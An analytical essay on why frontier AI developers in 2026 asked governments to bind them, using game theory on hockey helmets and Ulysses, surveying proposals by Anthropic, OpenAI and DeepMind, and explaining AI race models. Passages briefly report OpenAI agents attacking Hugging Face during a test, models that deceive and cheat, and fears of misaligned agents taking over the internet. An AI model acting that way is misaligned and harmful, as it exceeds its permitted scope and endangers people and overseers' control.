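# AI developers asking to be bound: external prohibitions as commitment devices against their own race incentives

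## What it means for a firm to ask to be bound

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train some of the most capable AI models in existence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, executives and researchers at such companies were urging governments, rivals and outside bodies to restrain the whole field, because they saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own. A company that thinks it is moving too fast can slow down without anyone's permission, but writers on precommitment, or self-binding, give two reasons why someone might still want a rule against their own conduct: rivals would exploit any restraint, and they might later change their own mind.

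### Hockey helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why professional hockey players still went without helmets, published shortly after a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many players believed a helmet would make them less effective, others feared ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. One unnamed player said that playing without a helmet was foolish and that he did it because the others did. If the league required helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind."

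It is unclear how many players agreed with him. Schelling quoted only this one player, whom *Newsweek* took to speak for many. A 2005 column in the *Taipei Times* states that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but it cites no ballot, and Schelling's paper mentions none. The argument, however, requires only that players would rather everyone wore a helmet than no one did.

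The column explains the mechanism well. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or intimidate his opponents more, which improves his team's chances of winning. Once the opponents take their helmets off too, the advantage cancels out and only the extra danger remains.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two opposing players gains 2 points from being the only one without a helmet and loses 2 points when only the opponent goes without. Wearing a helmet is worth 1 point to each player for the protection. If neither wears one, both score zero. Each cell lists the player's own payoff first and the opponent's second.

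| | Opponent wears a helmet | Opponent goes bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| Player wears a helmet | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player goes bareheaded | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent wears a helmet, the player gets 1 by wearing one and 2 by going without. If the opponent doesn't wear one, the player gets −1 with a helmet and 0 without. The player does better without a helmet in both cases. The opponent reasons the same way, so both go without and get 0, although each would get 1 if both wore helmets.

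Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In Schelling's definition, each person has a choice that is best for him whatever the other does, but always prefers that the other not make that choice. Both are better off if neither makes it than if both do. Schelling calls the result an "inefficient equilibrium" because nobody can gain by changing alone, although everybody would gain if all changed.

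The dilemma arises whenever the value of safety, *s*, is above zero but below the value of the competitive edge, *e*. If *s* were larger than *e*, players would wear helmets without a rule. So anyone who says "I would hold back, but only under a rule" is claiming that the danger is real but matters less to them than the gain from competing.

A rule that binds both players removes the bottom row and the right-hand column of the table, which leaves each player with 1. A fine would also work if it exceeded *e* minus *s*, which is 1 point here. A rule that binds only one player leaves him worse off than no rule, since he drops from 0 to −1 while his opponent gets 2. This explains the interest in a common rule, one that applies to every competing developer at once.

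With more than two players, a limit can be worth having even if some don't accept it. Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together while everyone else continues without restraint. The members will resent the free riders, who gain even more. Sometimes the group must include nearly everyone. Schelling notes that if enough ships hunt whales without limit, the whalers who hold back cannot gain, however many of them there are.

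Requiring an action can also change its payoffs. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks that of a baseball batter whose league requires one. Similarly, investors might read a company's voluntary slowdown as a sign that it is falling behind, but they would plausibly have less reason to do so if the law required the slowdown.

In the AI case, going bareheaded corresponds to training new models at full speed, and the edge corresponds to the race incentive, which is the gain a firm expects from reaching a capability before its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same bind as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

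The comparison with hockey has limits. A player without a helmet mostly endangers himself, while a developer that hurries may also endanger its rivals and the public. A rule strict enough to satisfy the firms could therefore still be too lax for everyone else. The AI race also may not have the payoffs shown in the helmet table. Schelling distinguishes situations that need enforcement from those in which people behave well once they expect others to, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. If an AI firm would still gain by speeding up when all its rivals had slowed down, assurances alone will not hold.

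Hockey did not fit the table perfectly. *Helmet Holdouts* (Barry, 2019) reports that only about 30 percent of players still went without a helmet in the 1978–79 season, the last before the National Hockey League (NHL) made helmets mandatory. Most players already wore one, though no league rule required it, so for many of them safety must by then have outweighed the competitive edge of playing without one.

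### Ulysses at the mast

The other reason for wanting a rule is fear of one's own later choices, which applies even without a competitor. In book 12 of the *Odyssey* (in the translation on Perseids, a classical texts site), Ulysses tells his crew to tie him to the mast before the ship passes the Sirens, and to tie him more tightly if he begs for release. He fears the choice he will make once he hears the song.

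The social theorist Jon Elster built much of his work on self-binding around the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. His chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) sorts the things people guard against into passion, change of preference, and time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best for the planner when made is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. People protect themselves by removing an option, penalising it, delaying access to it, or keeping themselves ignorant of it. A commitment device is an arrangement of this kind, made in advance to remove or penalise a choice one expects to be tempted by later.

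In *Rational Self-Commitment*, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007) restates a stricter definition from Elster. A person commits herself if she acts now to remove some of her later options without adding any, and if doing so is easier than making the right choice unaided later. Ropes meet this definition, but a fine strictly does not, because she can still choose the option and pay.

Binding yourself in advance makes sense only if you have reason to distrust your later judgement. Verbeek compares Ulysses, who has such a reason, with an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repellent and can see that older boys do not. The boy would be silly to take a vow of chastity, because he has no reason to distrust the judgement he will have at sixteen. Likewise, a developer has grounds for binding itself if it expects to loosen its safety limits because investors are pressing or a rival has just released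 something, but not if it expects to loosen them because research has shown the danger to be smaller than feared.

It is hard to write a limit that holds under the pressure but can change with the evidence, partly because people inside the company can find it difficult to tell the two apart. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI. In the same passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, he warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

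Binding oneself usually requires someone else to enforce the commitment. One of Schelling's (1980) examples of self-command is the Christmas savings account, which a bank offers to people who are poor at saving. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza on kings who instruct their judges to disregard even the king if he orders something contrary to established law. Judges who refuse such an order are following the king's earlier instruction, as Ulysses' crew did when they refused to untie him.

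An external prohibition is a limit that someone other than the firm sets and enforces, normally by law or treaty. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Mink reports that Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards of roughly this sort, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

A firm can also try to bind itself through its own charter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". His remark is about how the organisation's own motives might change, and does not mention rivals.

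### Why one rule may not solve both problems

Developers thus describe both a rival problem and a later-self problem, which need different remedies. A limit meant to solve the rival problem has to apply to competitors too. To restrain its later self, a firm needs a limit it cannot undo, and even a monopolist might need one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes unilateral from multilateral commitments and conditional from unconditional ones. A firm can sensibly offer a rival a conditional commitment, such as "I will hold back if you do", but a commitment against its later self has to be unconditional, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before hearing the Sirens.

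A law could stop every company from training models above a certain size but let a minister grant exemptions on request. No firm would lose ground to another on the day the law took effect. But any firm that later changed its mind could ask for an exemption, so the law would not fully bind firms to their earlier choice. Even a rule without an exemption clause can lapse. Barry reports that the NHL dropped its helmet requirement for the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons before restoring it.

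An unbreakable clause in one company's charter would hold its future managers to the plan but would not bind its rivals, which would leave the company in the −1 cell of the table. The problems can also make each other worse, since a rival's progress may change a firm's mind.

### The limits at issue

Some proposals would ban particular capabilities or uses outright. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper included government restrictions on certain uses of AI, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Other proposals attach conditions to training or release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

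Another group of proposals calls for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, up to and including a pause. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The kind of limit matters when judging a firm's request, because a cap on speed would affect its main business, while a ban on a use it never meant to sell would have almost no effect.

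Asking for any of these is not yet a commitment device. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that takes no sacrifice to make and binds nobody. For example, after seeing Green's injury, the player Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he still played without one.

The Taipei Times column argues that the rules people support may reveal more about their values than their individual choices do. By that reasoning, a player who goes without a helmet but votes to require helmets is not a hypocrite, and neither is a developer that races while asking for a limit. But a vote can produce a rule that the voter must obey, while a developer's public statement doesn't bind it unless somebody turns the request into law.

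### Help or advantage

A firm that asks for regulation may want help doing what it thinks is right, or it may want an advantage. Elster, who once treated constitutions as a form of self-binding, came to take the second possibility more seriously. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his view: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old position, and he points out that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself by putting wax in their ears.

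Schelling noted in a footnote that getting a group to restrain itself is that group's problem and "not necessarily ours", because the group may be conspirators organising a monopoly. Outsiders may struggle to tell competitors who agree to hold back for safety from those who do so for profit. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Legislators face a similar question when a company's executives ask for limits and its lobbyists want looser ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that OpenAI's policy paper was a real improvement on earlier ones. He also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in lobbying through Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours industry-friendly rules.

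Both motives can be present at once. Each player benefits from the move from 0 to 1 in the table, so a firm's gain from a rule doesn't prove bad faith. But some may gain more than others. The defenceman Harold Snepsts told Barry that his junior team issued everyone the same brand of helmet, and that his slid up and down on his head. A rule requiring that brand would have protected every player but favoured those it fitted. The NHL's actual rule was uneven in another way, because it bound players who entered the league after June 1, 1979, but let anyone who had signed a first professional contract before then sign a waiver and play without a helmet. The last player to do so retired in 1997.

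## What AI executives and staff have asked for

AI companies and their staff have publicly asked for limits on frontier AI since at least 2023. Their requests have included licences, safety tests, international inspectors and, by November 2026, a legal waiting period before one AI model may help build the next. How far each request would bind a developer depends on what the rule would limit, who would enforce it, and whether the company offers to accept it before its rivals do or only when they do.

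### Licences and warnings, 2023 to January 2026

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, which he did not specify. The agency could withdraw the licence of a developer that broke safety standards.

Later that month he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed international inspections of the most powerful systems, modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at nuclear sites. They also suggested that developers might agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted the limits decided democratically and warned against applying "similar standards to technology far below this bar", so smaller developers would have been exempt.

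The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a one-sentence statement that month saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no rules. TIME noted that no employees of Meta, another leading developer, had signed.

A few lab employees later endorsed outright prohibitions. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, but left them to decide what to ban.

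At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that companies could not slow down while geopolitical rivals built the same technology at a similar pace, because an agreement with those rivals would be hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. In Schelling's terms, the group holding back had to include everyone for Hassabis, while Amodei thought a very small group could gain by holding back as long as China lacked the chips.

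### June 2026: a conditional offer and a release gate

Anthropic made its own conditional offer in *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to June 4, 2026. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems. The company warned that this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. It thought the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

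Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had a way to check on one another and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of the company's behaviour rather than a promise. The condition is also demanding, because several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped.

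Anthropic explained why verifying a pause is hard. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. Earlier arms control regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build. A credible pause would also need a trigger, a condition for ending it and somebody to settle disputes, and the company proposed none of these. It committed to researching verification and bringing governments and other developers together, but its offer does not require Anthropic to slow down until the verification systems exist.

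The company considered pausing first and decided against it. It wrote that a pause by one lab was "achievable immediately" but would change which lab was in the lead without creating the wider deliberation it wanted.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published in June, Amodei asked for legislation that the United States could pass without waiting for other countries. It would regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. If a model was trained with more than a set amount of computing power, qualified outsiders would test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

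Anthropic had previously concentrated on transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei said this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. He now thought the evidence was clear enough, citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find software security flaws.

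Such a law would bind Anthropic and its US rivals at the same time, so no company would have to promise to go first. But the blocking power in the June proposal applied to deployment but not to training, and one of Amodei's four risks, automated research, can arise inside a company before any customer has access to the model. He acknowledged that the most powerful systems might eventually need stricter treatment, closer to that of nuclear materials, but thought it was too early to design it.

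OpenAI's June request, by contrast, was about speed. While setting out plans for what TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* describes as the company's "third phase", Altman and Pachocki called for an international body able to slow frontier development if needed. The words "if needed" leave much to the discretion of whoever runs the body, and a developer could sincerely support it while still opposing every actual slowdown.

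### Three regulators

By mid-July the heads of all three leading labs had published regulatory proposals, which Axios compared in *Behind the Curtain*. They all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, and a body that could restrict access to dangerous ones. They also wanted the United States to set the terms, and none wanted a broad crackdown on AI. They disagreed mainly over who should have the final say.

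Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release from its first day. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition for selling a model. Altman, writing in the *Financial Times*, again drew a comparison with the IAEA and proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

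Hassabis's plan won unusual praise from competitors. According to Axios, its admirers include Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Elon Musk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Of the plans proposed, it would also bind developers least at first. While reviews remain voluntary, a company that delays a model after a bad result can still lose customers to one that skipped the review.

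Altman's forum also covers foreign developers, whom a US agency could not easily control. It has the most leverage over developers who need American models. OpenAI has its own models, so the threat of losing access would do little to restrain it, although the threat of losing markets might.

By then, the US government had begun to intervene without a settled system. Axios reports that the government restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice that summer over fears of cyberattacks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The three executives were therefore comparing the rules they wanted with improvised ones, as well as with no rules at all.

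### Employees ask for the means to slow down

On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers warn that automated AI research could push capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society may need the option to buy time. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

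The signers did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as meant for use only if a slowdown became necessary. The statement does not specify what the tools would be, who would decide to use them, or on what evidence. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the narrow request was deliberate and wise because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether the time to act has come.

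A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list made on July 28 has 1,134 signers, 267 of whom withheld their names. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports 1,273 signers two days later, and Willison reports 1,324. The total later reached 1,386.

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, estimated on the first evening what share of each company's staff had signed.

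| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These numbers are rough because Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn and counted signatures by searching the statement's web page. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or not seen the statement in its first hours. Still, Anthropic had about a fifth of the staff in the table but supplied half of the signatures, so the statement represents opinion at Anthropic better than at Google.

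Senior people were more likely to sign than these shares suggest. Mowshowitz's list of prominent signers includes Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. It does not include Altman or Hassabis.

Signers also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that because nobody was willing to stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Gao's colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted to start with laws requiring developers to disclose more about training and their internal use of models.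 Geoff Penington, another OpenAI signer, pointed out that coordination among competitors raises antitrust problems, which is one reason to involve a government.

These signatures don't commit the signers' employers. The companies' own endorsements, which Mowshowitz quotes, were more guarded than the strongest comments from staff. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive had signed. Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta, though employees of both signed. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

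Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, told Mowshowitz's readers why he found the statement too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it. He also thought "address emerging risks" was ambiguous, because the public might take it to mean the security failures of current models, while the signers meant machines that could escape human control. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants a binding rule, because a government could satisfy the request by funding research into verification without limiting any developer.

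### September: from release to speed

Pachocki called for mandatory safety standards in his September essay *An Alien Mind*. This went further than the employees' statement, which did not ask for obligations.

Amodei himself asked for a slowdown on September 12. An Anthropic employee had resigned over safety concerns days earlier, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This went further than his June request for power to hold back finished products.

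Amodei gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

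He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. A developer gains little by slowing down unless it uses the time for such research.

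Amodei divided his plan into three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be checked.

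In September, Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once and asked governments to require the same of its rivals, but Amodei made the limits on speed depend on other companies and countries. An evaluator inside a company can confirm that it has slowed down, which would help rivals trust one another, but having an evaluator there doesn't by itself slow the company down.

### The proposals of November 30

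Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the industry. He now outlined a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its contents, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

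- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
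- Above certain levels of capability, the law would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

The law would reach much further into a company's own work than the June proposal would. The waiting period, for example, limits what a developer may do with a model it has not sold to anybody. Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum, so that states could still pass stricter rules.

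The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it said it might lengthen, and safety and security work can continue during that time. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

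Anthropic is therefore willing to accept some disadvantage from going first, up to a point. Its own six-week wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law. A company that values caution but fears losing ground would be expected to do roughly this, though the gap alone does not prove that rivals are the reason. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that US labs are seldom more than a few months apart, which makes six weeks a substantial delay.

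Parekh also notes that Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments and did not make them permanent. The steps slow Anthropic now, but its managers can drop them next year, so the steps do not address the later-self problem. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong about this, slowing down would only delay the danger. His position is consistent with the company's June offer, since one can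 want the option of a pause without wanting to use it. But it gives little reason to expect Anthropic to press for the pause it said it would join.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* came out the same day under the names of Altman, Brockman and the company itself, so unlike Pachocki's essay, it speaks for OpenAI as a whole. The company considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wants to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that these limits would require proof of safeguards before each increase in capability, and could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

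Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future, and Faisal quotes them calling this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". The refusal appears unconditional, unlike Anthropic's offer in June. But it takes effect only once somebody decides that building a planned system would mean surrendering control, and OpenAI and its critics might disagree about when that was the case.

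Amodei's waiting period would slow every round of improvement, including the next one. OpenAI's limit on capability would let developers work at full speed until they approach it, so its effect depends on where it is set. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes OpenAI's two principles, neither of which contains a number or names an enforcer, and concludes that they amount to saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh if an independent body judges the safeguards, since it could refuse to let a developer continue, but Downes has a point if developers judge their own.

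### Who did not ask, and who objected

Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI developer xAI, conspicuously missing from the July signatures. Musk had praised Hassabis's plan that month. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that he and Altman also responded favourably to Amodei's plan in September. The signatures could be missing because xAI's staff disagreed, because they feared their employer's reaction, or because the organisers had few contacts there.

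Meta's position is also hard to infer from its employees' signatures. Its chief scientist signed in July, but that is no evidence that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants the same thing. Axios had heard earlier that month that Zuckerberg was preparing a memo of his own.

Parekh writes that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, openly disagreed with Amodei's September plan, while Hassabis and Nadella joined its supporters. Huang and Amodei had disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, according to Parekh. The dispute over open-source AI affects any common rule, because anyone can download an open-weight model once it is published, and a regulator cannot easily recall it after that. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign a July open letter defending such models. The company said it had never advocated banning them, but Amodei warned that people could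 misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress had done little to pass any. Stanton thought this might change once Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House could still resist a bill.

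Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should police itself. Most of the 2026 proposals give a government some role, but they differ in how much of the decision they would leave to the companies.

| Request in 2026 | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | Whether the company goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 4 | Pace of frontier development | Nobody named; developers would verify one another | Only if others verifiably slow down too |
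| Amodei, June | Release of models that fail safety tests | US government, with outside testers | Law would bind large developers together |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | Pace of frontier development, if needed | International body | Body could slow the whole field |
| Hassabis, July | Release, and later market access | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Reviews voluntary at first |
| Altman, July | Access to models and markets | US-led international forum | Certification for companies and countries |
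| Employees, July 28 | Nothing yet; they want tools for pacing | US government would support an international effort | Signatures bind no employer |
| Amodei, September 12 | Rate of capability gains | Companies and governments together | Yes on outside evaluators, no on speed |
| Amodei, November 30 | Training, release and use of models to improve successors | Government or licensed testers | Partly, with a 14-day wait and a training delay |
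| OpenAI, November 30 | How far AI exceeds human ability | Shared standards; no enforcer in the two principles | Asks every frontier lab to commit |

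## How competition defeats restraint by one firm, and what a common rule changes

Most developers who asked for limits in 2026 said they did so because a firm that slows down alone loses its place to a rival. In most of the models researchers have built of races where every competitor would suffer the same disaster, the competitors race anyway, because each compares what it would lose by arriving late with only the part of the danger that its own restraint would remove. This weakens the objection that developers don't need a law because a firm that believes a catastrophe would destroy it along with everyone else should slow down out of self-interest.

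### Why shared ruin does not stop a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

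Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals', and capability can lie anywhere between 0 and μ. If a team slightly lowers its safety level *s*, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, where *e* measures how much it minds losing to a rival. The added risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and five teams on 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk. The disaster is equally bad in all these cases, but teams take more risk when they have more rivals or mind losing to them more.

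*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who can each be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. If the system is safe, the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and if it isn't, both suffer the same loss. Because a player would suffer that loss whether it deployed first or second, the size of the loss has no effect on its choice.

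Suppose deploying a system reduces a player's payoff by 1, the system has an even chance of being safe, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 10. Going first beats going second once the prize exceeds 2, but deploying has a positive expected value only once the prize exceeds 12. Between these thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a catastrophe reduced each player's payoff by 100 instead, the region would extend from 2 to 102.

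A player who believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of a safe system at 60 percent and its rival's at 50 percent, going first reduces the expected loss by 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so fear of catastrophe makes this player move faster. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in remarks by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

The loss cancels out only if one player's restraint makes no difference because the other deploys anyway, and just as dangerously. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, a philosophy teacher says that students who ask why anyone is still building such systems are usually told "if we don't build it, then they will", and disputes that answer. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so a player has to take its rival's acceleration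 as given.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the best case that self-interest alone can produce restraint. They model states rather than firms. Two states can each pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing is assumed to carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each does best by pausing, and a prohibition would add little. If they fear it less, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. If they fear it less still, they race, even though both may expect the race to end in ruin. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other tries to overtake it.

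So the objection is right about competitors who are frightened enough. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a stable pause is limited but growing as more people take the danger seriously. A developer that offers to slow down only if its rivals do, as Anthropic did in June, is describing a situation in which fear of catastrophe alone is not enough to make firms slow down.

### The price of one more month

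*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that holding back achieves nothing. In its model, labs still race even though slowing down makes the industry safer and each lab takes its own possible ruin into account.

Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth *Π*. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning the prize.

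Delay reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime, so the labs understand more by the time they reach each level of capability. But delay also means more months running dangerous systems, which offsets part of the gain. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay, where hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race.

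A common rule delays every lab by a month, so no lab's chance of winning changes. The only loss is that the payoff comes a month later, which lowers its value by the monthly discount rate *r*. The labs as a group therefore accept another month of delay if *V* ≥ *r*.

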